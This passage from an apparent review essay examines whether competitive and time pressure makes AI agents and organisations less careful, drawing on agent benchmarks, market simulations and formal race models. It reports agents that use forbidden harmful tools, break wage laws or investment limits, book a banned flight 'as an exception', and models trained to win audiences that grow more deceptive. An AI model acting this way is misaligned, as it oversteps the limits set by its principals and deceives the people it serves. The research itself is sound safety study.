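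Running two models side by side also uses more computing power, but AgileThinker still scored higher than either of the other designs when its two models had to share limited capacity.

AgileThinker lost in Snake at both ends of the range. With 32,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.83 and the planning agent scored 0.96, so dividing the work lowered the score when time was plentiful. At 4,000 tokens, it scored 0.42 and the reactive agent scored 0.48. When Wen and colleagues repeated the hard games with DeepSeek V3.2, a newer model, the reactive agent narrowly won two of the three at 4,000 tokens. Under enough time pressure, an agent that uses an unfinished plan can do worse than one that ignores it.

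Time pressure here is relative to the model's speed. Each token took about 0.047 seconds on DeepSeek's service, so 4,000 tokens gave the agent roughly three minutes per move. These were slow models playing very slow games, and faster computers would change the speeds at which each design does best. The pattern is more likely to last, because it comes from agents reasoning about a state that is out of date.

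Cutting the reasoning short did not work. When Wen and colleagues stopped R1 at a token limit and made it act at every step, it scored 0.01, while the model that didn't reason scored 0.39. Reasoning that is cut off partway often contains no decision. Asking for shorter reasoning was also unreliable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often exceeded the thinking budget the researchers had set.

### Learning when to stop thinking

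R1 may have adapted so badly to a running clock because it had learned to reason in environments that didn't change while it was thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained agents while the clock was running. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to play Snake and Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic.

Their method changed ordinary training in three ways. The agent practised in games that kept moving while it reasoned. It received new observations partway through its reasoning, so it could revise its decision when a car approached. The games started slowly and gradually sped up, until they moved every 50 tokens, or about two short sentences.

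On the Snake tasks used in training, at the highest speed, an agent trained in games that paused while it thought earned 2% of the possible reward. Training in games that kept moving raised this to 55%, letting the agent observe the game while it thought raised it to 60%, and increasing the speed gradually during training raised it to 85%.

The researchers also trained a reactive agent that acted without reasoning. The agents that had learned to reason under time pressure matched or beat it at every speed tested. On the tasks used in training, Schneider's method beat the reactive agent by an average of 33%. The reactive agent also lost more when it faced a new task, which fits the idea that quick responses work best in familiar situations.

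The agents' failures explain the advantage. In a version of Frogger that none of them had trained on, the frog had to cross the road and come back. The table compares an agent trained in a waiting world, one trained with a strict limit on its reasoning before each action, and one trained with Schneider's full method.

| Training | Tokens per step | Failed by acting too late | Failed by a wrong move | Won |
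|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world waits | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| Strict limit | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Full method | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| The world waits | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Strict limit | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Full method | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The agent trained in an environment that waited for its moves never made a wrong move, but it still lost every game at the higher speed. The agent with the strict limit always acted in time but usually chose badly. The agent trained with the full method sometimes risked being late to think longer, and the benefit outweighed the risk.

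This is the best evidence in the section that time pressure doesn't have to eliminate deliberation. An agent can adapt by learning when thinking is worth the delay. The training is a form of design-time deliberation, since the agent learns from its mistakes before anyone uses it.

The evidence is still narrow, covering one small model in two simple games, with time measured in tokens. The method also requires the trainer to slow the environment down, which is possible in a game but not on a street. The comparison with other methods depends on the setting too. AgileThinker, which did well in Wen's games, earned an average of only 18% of the reward on the new tasks, compared with 83% for Schneider's method. But this version of AgileThinker used a small model trained in an environment that waits for each action, and it had at most 400 tokens per step instead of thousands.

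### Moving the thought out of the game

A slow model can also reason between games and write instructions for a fast one. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher for Jev. The teacher studied games that Jev had lost, returned to saved positions, and tried other moves while the game was paused or slowed down. It then wrote short rules, such as releasing the jump button in Mario before jumping again. Jev tested the rules at full speed, and the teacher revised them.

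The researchers adopted new rules only if they improved Jev's score on a separate set of games. After two rounds, Jev's average on the final test games had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game. The teacher took no part in the final games, so its reasoning didn't delay any moves. The same rules also raised the average scores of three other models, although some got worse at particular games.

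Practice mattered more than advice. When the teacher wrote rules after only reading about Jev's failures, one round of teaching left the score at 13.1, slightly below its starting point. When both teacher and student also practiced, the score rose to 19.4. A developer who hopes to replace slow thought with a fast rule therefore has to test the rule at the speed at which the agent will use it. Even after two rounds, Jev made less than a quarter of the progress needed for full marks.

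Wen and colleagues tried a related idea, having R1 write a program to play each game. This worked for crossing the road, where a program can search through possible sequences of moves. It worked badly in Snake, because a typical program searched only five moves ahead and missed later traps. The score for crossing the road fell from 0.94 to 0.35 as the time per step shrank. R1 had to write its program while the traffic was moving, so it lost much of the benefit of thinking in advance.

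### Buyers that take the first offer

Racing pressure selects against careful agents only if customers or their software choose faster ones. Poor scores alone don't remove an agent from a market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a strong tendency to favor speed in AI agents that shop on people's behalf.

The researchers built a simulated market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. Its instructions were to meet every requirement at the lowest price. The customer's gain was

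gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Response time doesn't appear in the formula, so a fast reply was worth nothing to the customer.

Agents still favored the fastest reply, accepting the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. The smallest gap they mention falls below that range. When GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. At those rates, a business that always replied third would need 4.5 times as much profit per sale to earn as much as one that always replied first.

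This doesn't look like a general preference for whatever comes first. In a separate test, the researchers put three identical businesses in the search results and varied their order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. A small model, Qwen3-4B, preferred the business listed last.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents settle for the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several, which could favour fast businesses even if the agents have no preference for speed. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. An experiment could separate the two explanations by delivering all the offers together, in random order, with each one's reply time marked. An agent that prefers speed would still favour the quickest business, while an agent that merely stops early would have no reason to.

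The explanation makes little difference to the businesses. A restaurant that spends a minute working out a cheaper meal for the customer loses the order to one that sends its standard price immediately. The slower restaurant's owner then has a reason to buy a faster sales agent before a better one. Competition can therefore select for quick replies even when no customer cares about speed.

How much customers lose when agents take the first offer is less clear, because that offer may be as good as the others. But when search results included 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which then reply first.

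Those models are also out of date. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on choices between New York hotels, showing each set of options in two orders. Five small open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, took the first-listed hotel between 88% and 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, though some still leaned towards one position.

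This is encouraging because it suggests that most newer models can compare offers they see side by side. But Kireyev's agents received all the options at once, so the test can't show whether they would have waited for a second offer. Nearly all of Bansal's strongest models also passed a test of list order, but then accepted the first proposal to arrive. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers influence AI shoppers, however, reports a strong bias towards options listed first.

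A company that wants to use a shopping agent can check this by having a poor offer arrive first and a clearly better one ten seconds later, then counting how often the agent waits.

### What customers pay for speed

People who choose AI products may also favour fast ones, and developers evidently expect them to. Pan and colleagues note that the makers of MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash promote both for their speed. In the games, a task cost about ten times as much with MiMo as with DeepSeek, but MiMo answered almost five times as fast, so it made more decisions in the same period. If the games lasted equally long, each MiMo answer cost only about twice as much.

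On Gaia2, Claude 4 Sonnet cost roughly three times as much as GPT-5 with low reasoning and was about as accurate, but it was much faster. A customer in 2025 could therefore pay more for speed without giving up accuracy. The comparison doesn't show how many customers did so, or whether speed was their reason for choosing Claude.

A faster model can also be cheaper. In Pan's games, GPT-6.1-sol cost about 46 times as much per task as Jev and took 36 times as long to answer. A firm that replaced it with Jev might be trying to save money, which it would have reason to do even without rivals. Sales of fast models alone therefore can't show whether firms buy them because of racing pressure or to save money.

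Customers can get faster answers by paying extra to run the same model on faster chips, which leaves the amount of deliberation unchanged, or by turning the reasoning down, which reduces it. Turning it down may be the right choice for an easy question. To show that customers are selecting against care, a provider would have to count how often they turn reasoning down on questions where it would have improved the answer.

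## Does pressure make AI agents less safe?

A company in a race can put its AI agents under pressure by cutting their thinking budgets so that they answer sooner, telling them that time is short, or rewarding them in training for beating a rival.

Stated deadlines, small thinking budgets and competition for customers are different kinds of pressure, though people often treat them as the same. An agent told "I need this in ten minutes" can often reason for as long as it did before, because only the wording of the request has changed. An agent with a small thinking budget may not have been told of any deadline. And a model can learn to exaggerate because exaggeration wins customers, even if it has plenty of time to write each advertisement.

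The timed tests described so far mostly measured lost performance, such as when an agent thinks too long and misses a taxi. Breaking a rule to catch the taxi is a different problem, and detecting it takes a different kind of test.

### When the safe tool keeps failing

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 5,874 tasks involving hacking, biological hazards, chemical hazards, or an AI spreading and gaining influence without permission. In each task the agent had a safe tool and a harmful one, both simulated, and was told that either would finish the job. Its instructions named the harmful tool, described the damage it would do and warned against using it. But the safe tool always returned an error, with a notice that the agent had not caused it.

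An agent that gave up or used all 12 of its turns received a message adding pressure, then had another round. This could happen up to 12 times. Under time pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages, at first automatic notices, later came from senior executives. The other kinds of pressure were financial trouble, scarce resources, threats to the agent's survival, offers of power, and hints that nobody was checking. The score is the share of tasks in which the agent ever used the harmful tool.

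| Model | No pressure | All six kinds of pressure | Time pressure | All six kinds, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
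| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 64.2% |

Under pressure, o3 had the best score and Gemini 2.5 Pro the worst. Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered "no" in over 99% of cases.

The last column shows how much the good scores depended on wording. In one task, the harmful tool's name referred to forcing "privilege escalation", which means gaining access rights one shouldn't have. In another version, the name mentioned only direct access to a log, though the warning and the consequences stayed the same. When the tools had harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's score across all tasks rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the models react to alarming words more than they reason about consequences.

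The first two columns aren't directly comparable because the score without pressure covers one round, while the score with pressure covers up to 13, giving the agent more chances to fail. If an agent had a 4.7% chance of using the harmful tool in every round, whatever the messages said, its chance of using it at least once in 13 rounds would be 1 − 0.953¹³, or about 46.5%. GPT-4o's score rose from 4.7% to 46.1%, so repetition alone could account for the whole increase.

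But repetition doesn't explain everything. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.0 Flash would have reached about 39%, half its actual score. About 8.5% of GPT-4o's failures came before any pressure message and 22% came in the round after the first one, whereas a constant chance of failure would put roughly 10% in each. The calculation also overestimates the scores of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, probably because a model that refuses a task once tends to keep refusing it. Running agents through 13 rounds with calm messages would have shown how much of the increase came from the pressure.

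Time pressure, at 46.4%, was about as harmful as the other five kinds, whose averages ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial trouble, which included losing customers to competitors. In all six, the safe tool never works and increasingly senior people want the job done. The similar averages suggest that these shared conditions cause much of the effect. The time messages also described the consequences of delay and closer monitoring, so the 46.4% isn't the effect of a deadline alone.

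### When a rule stands between the agent and its target

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that has to get someone to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight. It searches every rail route and finds the fastest train arrives five hours late. Then it decides that the traveller's arrival matters more than the rule and books a flight "as an exception". When the wording is not urgent, the agent in the same situation apologises and says no permitted route is available.

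Researchers measured the average share of rules that AI agents followed at each step in travel planning, web browsing, other software tasks and a medical scenario. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 71% under low pressure to 55% under high pressure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 69% to 47%. GPT-4o also reached its goal more often under high pressure, 69% of the time instead of 61%, so breaking rules seems to have helped it.

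The researchers also tried hiding the pressure from the part of the agent that made the plan, while a separate part dealt with the failing tools and urgent messages. Under high pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 56% of the rules instead of 47%, but GPT-4o improved by less than two percentage points. Developers can use this method without slowing the agent down, but judging by these figures, it is a partial remedy at best.

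Ling, Han and Wang (2026) provide better evidence of cause and effect in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, on economic decisions over 30 periods. In one scenario, an agent set wages and had to keep labour costs near a target. The target became stricter every ten periods and ended at 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. In a matched control, the target never changed.

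No model broke the law in the control or in the first 20 periods with the stricter targets. In the last ten periods with those targets, Qwen3-Max paid an illegal wage every time, DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 70% of the time, and three other models did so about half to two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did.

GPT-5.4 was less reliable when it managed investments. A rule limited how much of the fund it could put into one risky asset, and it kept to that limit for the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, it broke the limit in all 20 periods that followed. Across the eight models, the average violation rate rose from 0% in the first ten periods to 87.5% in the next ten.

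In separate one-off decisions about the same kind of limit, all eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed it. But when they had only a target for returns and no such request, two of them exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time. A company that tests its agents only with improper requests would miss this behavior.

These agents had enough time, but they broke rules when no permitted action would meet the target. In the wage test, a stricter target did no harm when the agents could still meet it lawfully. The Tokyo trip and the PropensityBench tasks have the same structure. A deadline is therefore likely to be most dangerous when it makes the safe route impossible, for example when approval takes an hour and a rival will act within ten minutes. A race can also create a target that can't be met lawfully, for instance when an agent has to match the costs of a competitor that underpays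 its staff.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) studied deadlines in a simulated market for second-hand goods. After 100 agents had traded for 30 days, the researchers ran copies of the market for another week under different instructions. In one copy, 20 of the agents received only the ordinary instructions, which told them to describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned. In another, the same 20 agents also had to complete three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. The researchers repeated this with five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three markets.

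Every model tried to promise the same item to several buyers more often when it had deadlines, and the total rose from 71 attempts to 107. The agents also made more deals, 1,921 instead of 1,457. At the rate without deadlines, that many deals would have led to about 94 attempts. More than half of the increase therefore came from the agents making more deals, though the deadlines also seem to have made such attempts somewhat more likely per deal. Only 12% of the agents met both targets with deadlines, up from 7% without them.

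Buyers under deadlines also fared worse. Of the purchases the 20 tested agents completed under deadlines, 19% involved a recorded failure by the seller, compared with 14% under ordinary instructions. In almost all of the deadline purchases with a failure, the seller had also promised the item to somebody else. The share of purchases with a seller failure rose by about ten percentage points in two of the markets and did not rise in the third, where GPT-5.5 controlled the other 80 agents. Wang and colleagues added the sales targets and the deadlines together, so their experiment can't show which of the two caused the worse results.

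### Training a model to beat a rival

Training changes how a model behaves in all later tasks, whereas instructions last for only one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

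The instructions told the models to stay truthful, but the winning messages were often less so. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The paper's summary gives these results:

| Task | Gain for the model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
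| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The two columns use different scales. The 6.3% means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's in 56.3% of comparisons instead of 50%. The 14.0% is a relative increase in deceptive pitches, from 2.28% of all pitches to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. The researchers had GPT-4o check the pitches for deception three times. It flagged 1.8% to 2.5% of the original model's pitches and 2.5% to 2.7% of the trained model's, so the difference could easily be chance.

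The sales figures also come from two different training runs. The run that gained 6.3% in sales had only 5.7% more deception. The election figures come from two different models, and the one with 22.3% more disinformation gained 2.4% in votes. The social media figures do come from a single run and are the most striking. Disinformation rose from 1.7% of Qwen's posts to 4.8%. But after the same training, Llama's engagement rose by 2.4% and its disinformation fell by 29%.

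El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Populist rhetoric and deceptive marketing again increased, by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and the promotion of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Competition still rewarded some kinds of dishonesty with this audience, but the size of the effect depends heavily on who is judging.

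Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. They were asked which description would make them more likely to buy, and a buyer who later finds that the product contains no silicone may choose differently next time. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might reduce the problem.

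These models were under no time pressure and reasoned before writing each message, so the experiment is evidence about competition in general, with little bearing on haste. It still matters for remedies, because a rule giving every seller more time would leave the reward for exaggeration in place as long as customers couldn't check the claims.

### Does more thinking make conduct safer?

In some tests, models respond more safely when they reason more, as we would expect if hurrying makes agents less safe by cutting their reasoning short. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests models on harmful requests whose parts are scattered through a long text, so the model has to combine them to see what the user wants. As OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b reasoned more, its rate of safe responses rose from 7% to 60% and then to 76%. With texts of 64,000 tokens, the larger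 GPT-oss-120b's rate rose from 12% to 40% and then to 63%. A company that set this model to its lowest reasoning effort for faster replies would get far fewer safe responses to such requests.

The smaller model improved mainly because it noticed the harm more often. It failed to recognise the harmful purpose in 73% of cases at the lowest effort and 13% at the highest. In PropensityBench, by contrast, the models already knew they shouldn't use the tool, so extra time to notice the danger would have helped them less.

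Jiang and Tang tested something close to this by asking agents to criticise their own plans before acting. Under high pressure, GPT-4o kept 53% of the rules with this step and 55% without it, while the smaller Qwen3-32B did very slightly better with it. They conclude that stronger reasoning helps a model find excuses. Models do make excuses, as the Tokyo example shows, but a difference of less than two percentage points is weak evidence that reflection makes matters worse. GPT-4o also kept far more rules under high pressure than the weakest model they tested, which kept 32%.

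By contrast, a small experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found that an instruction to pursue profit made o4-mini about 20 percentage points more permissive at low or normal reasoning effort, but only about 3 points more permissive at high effort. The paper suggests that the instruction works through shallow processing, which more careful reasoning can override. The experiment had only ten trials per condition, so the result does little more than justify a larger one.

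The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines models' tendency to prioritize protecting one party over comparing the harm each choice would do. More thinking reduced this tendency in several models, but the effect varied across models. Inserting thoughts about protection into a model's reasoning affected its choices.

All these tests let the model finish thinking before anything else happened. When conditions keep changing, a late decision can itself be dangerous. *RT-Safe* (2026) describes a real-time driving test with eight models and 288 drives at each setting. Raising the models' reasoning effort above the provider's default increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per drive, but the task completion rate didn't show this harm because it stayed at about 94% to 95%.

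The likely cause is delay, since a car that brakes half a second late can crash even if its driver reasoned well. One model instead had fewer collisions at higher effort than at its low default, and the fewest at medium effort. Even at the default settings, fewer than 1% of drives were both successful and safe, so these models were far from fit to drive at any setting. Delay can also do harm outside traffic. *Late but Valuable* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory, where a late answer from the model may waste a cell culture sample.

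Reducing an agent's reasoning can thus make it safer or less safe. Reducing it is likely to do harm when the danger is hard to spot and the situation won't change while the agent thinks, as when it reviews a long contract or a suspicious request. When the danger is obvious and getting closer, a quick response may be safer, preferably one the designers have worked out and tested beforehand.

### From simulations to real use

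None of these agents could hurt anyone or lose real money. Jiang and Tang regard their results as a lower bound, because agents in real jobs would also face emotional pressure from people and the threat of legal liability. They may be right, but legal liability might equally lead a developer to build a more careful agent. Jiang and Tang also designed their scenarios so that the rules conflict with the goal, which isn't the case in most ordinary tasks.

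A model may also realise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than it would in real use and look safer than it is, or treat the scenario as fiction with nothing at stake and look more dangerous than it is. Comparing a pressured version with a calm one removes this problem only if the model is equally likely to recognise both as tests. That seems doubtful in PropensityBench, where a series of increasingly desperate messages from executives about one broken tool looks more staged than the plain task does. This is less of a concern in the wage experiment, because its two versions differ only in whether a number changes every ten periods.

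The effects of pressure can also be hard to tell from those of forgetting. Agents on long jobs often replace their full history with a summary, which may leave out a rule. If this happens during a rushed job, researchers may mistakenly blame the rush when the agent breaks the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a design that separates the two by independently varying whether the task is urgent, whether the summary has lost the rule, and whether a forbidden tool is within reach. There is always a safe way to finish the task, so a violation can't be due to an impossible task.

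Even a perfectly realistic test of this kind would measure the violation rate only in the situations it contains. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a month, the safe route fails in one task in a thousand, and the agents then take the harmful route 10% of the time, about the rate for o3 under pressure. That makes 100 violations a month. If a race leads the company to set deadlines so tight that the safe route fails ten times as often, there will be 1,000 violations a month, although the model is no more inclined to break rules than before. The company can measure how often the safe route fails from its own records.

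## Do organizations in a race decide less carefully?

Managers set an AI agent's deadlines and decide how much checking a product gets before release. In formal models of races between AI developers, a developer that takes more care is less likely to finish first.

### Why rivals would cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

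Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival. Against this gain of ε × s × e/μ, the team makes a disaster more likely by ε whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. Cutting safety stops paying when the two are equal:

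s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

An extra rival doesn't change what a small cut gains. But it makes the cut cheaper, because a team that seldom wins seldom suffers from its own carelessness. With μ = 1, the formulas for the model's three information settings give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
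|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a weak team learns that it can win only by taking risks, and a strong team learns when someone is close behind. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

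*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses a later model and reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about the effects of rivals knowing each other's progress. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, but those who discover that they are close cut more corners, so this knowledge can increase or reduce safety overall.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

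*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

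The paper identifies a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that achieves it. Firms race even above that number because, as Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and AGI has a 15% chance of causing one, whoever builds it. For a firm sure to win, building AGI is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. A firm that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −15. A firm that joins the race with a 50% chance of winning can expect −10.75, which is better than staying out. If nobody built AGI, each firm would get 0.

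Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes escape this by committing to a slower, safer course. If rivals believe the commitment, they should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. It also makes AGI safer if there are few enough firms for AGI to be worth having, but more dangerous if the number of firms is above that critical level.

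*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a related conclusion with a different kind of model, in which such a race stops only if the racers themselves have to bear the losses from ruin.

These firms have two reasons to hurry. They want to be first, and others bear part of the harm they risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two. In the paper's scenario, three labs begin with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they chose one research pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and run a 4.1% risk.

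If Gan first removes the prize for arriving early, over 90% of that gap in risk disappears. The share depends on the order of removal, and averaging over both orders gives 65%. That average drops to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Both the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how much being first would have to matter for labs to race this hard, not that real labs do.

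Gan is also less hopeful that one lab can slow the others by example. When a lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and with some kinds of prize they may not slow down at all.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists as *Racing to Ruin*, presents a new model in which a firm that has paused can start again. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's technology has run ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. Both firms keep racing when the danger is low, as in the earlier model. Unlike in that model, constant racing is not an equilibrium when the danger is high, because each firm does better by holding back.

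In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress again makes restraint harder to sustain. Knowing what a rival is doing helps because the firms can respond to each other's moves. In Armstrong's model it mostly hurts, because teams choose their precautions once and can use that knowledge only to judge how much risk they must take to win.

These models all assume that being careful slows a competitor down. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave real people the same choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players raced over at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and earned more immediate pay. Each unsafe move also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

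The preregistered predictions failed. Players made unsafe moves as often with a 60% maximum as with a 90% maximum, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, but this result depended on which other factors the analysis included. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

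### Haste in structural biology

The best measurements of haste come from science, where researchers compete for the credit of being first. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so outsiders can judge the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

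Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used what scientists could have known about a protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Compared with projects at the 10th percentile of predicted citations, projects at the 90th were four percentage points (60%) more likely to end up in a race between teams. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

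The link between a protein's promise and the poor quality of its structure changed little when Hill and Stein adjusted for how hard the protein was to work on. The link was weaker among government-funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups have less reason to race, and publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, against more than 80% for other scientists. Difficulty should affect both kinds of scientist, so it doesn't readily explain the difference. In a survey experiment across several fields, scientists who were led to expect strong competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

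This is strong evidence that racing pressure makes people less careful, even when the pressure isn't extreme. People evidently hurried even though losing a race didn't mean losing most of the reward. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. An earlier draft estimated that losing reduced a team's chance of publishing at all by only 2.6%.

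Other scientists later recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming about $120,000 per structure. A wider range of cost assumptions gives $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Having the first team take its time would have been cheaper. Scientists can improve a bad protein structure later, but not every mistake a company might make with a powerful AI system can be fixed afterward.

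Hill and Stein compared projects without tracking whether careful scientists leave the field, so their comparison is evidence of adaptation rather than selection. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) models selection over the longer run. Its simulated scientists compete to be first with a statistically significant result. A larger sample makes a study more reliable but takes longer to collect, so a rival may publish first. Successful strategies spread, and over time the population moves towards small samples and unreliable results.

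The damage is smaller when starting a study takes more resources, which makes running many small studies less attractive, and when scientists who come second still get a good reward. Tiokhin and colleagues show that selection for haste could happen in science, but we can't learn from a simulation whether it has.

### Companies that decide quickly

Business research seems to suggest the opposite. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) draws on interviews with the top managers of eight microcomputer companies in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing quickly. Four of the companies were fast, taking an average of 2.8 months to make a major decision, while the other four took 14 months.

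The fast companies used more information and compared more options. Their managers tracked orders, inventory, cash and competitors' moves daily, so they already knew the business well when they faced a big decision. At a company Eisenhardt calls Triumph, executives considered selling the firm's technology, closing down, changing direction or adjusting the existing plan. Within six weeks they had chosen a new strategy and product and drawn up a budget. Omicron's executives spent a year deciding whether to change strategy and another six months choosing the new one. At Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on a single product idea for most of a year, and the rest of the team rejected it when he presented it.

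In these eight companies, the number of months a decision took was a misleading measure of care. The slow companies spent much of their time arguing, postponing and waiting for one option to fail before looking for another. The fast companies analysed each option less deeply, but they did much of their thinking in advance by keeping up with the facts.

The fast companies also performed better. Zap's sales rose by 50% in the year after the study, while Neutron, a slow company, went bankrupt. Eisenhardt calls this evidence tenuous, since many things affect performance, and warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive could be fatal. Poor performance may also have slowed decisions, because managers of a failing company probably find it harder to agree.

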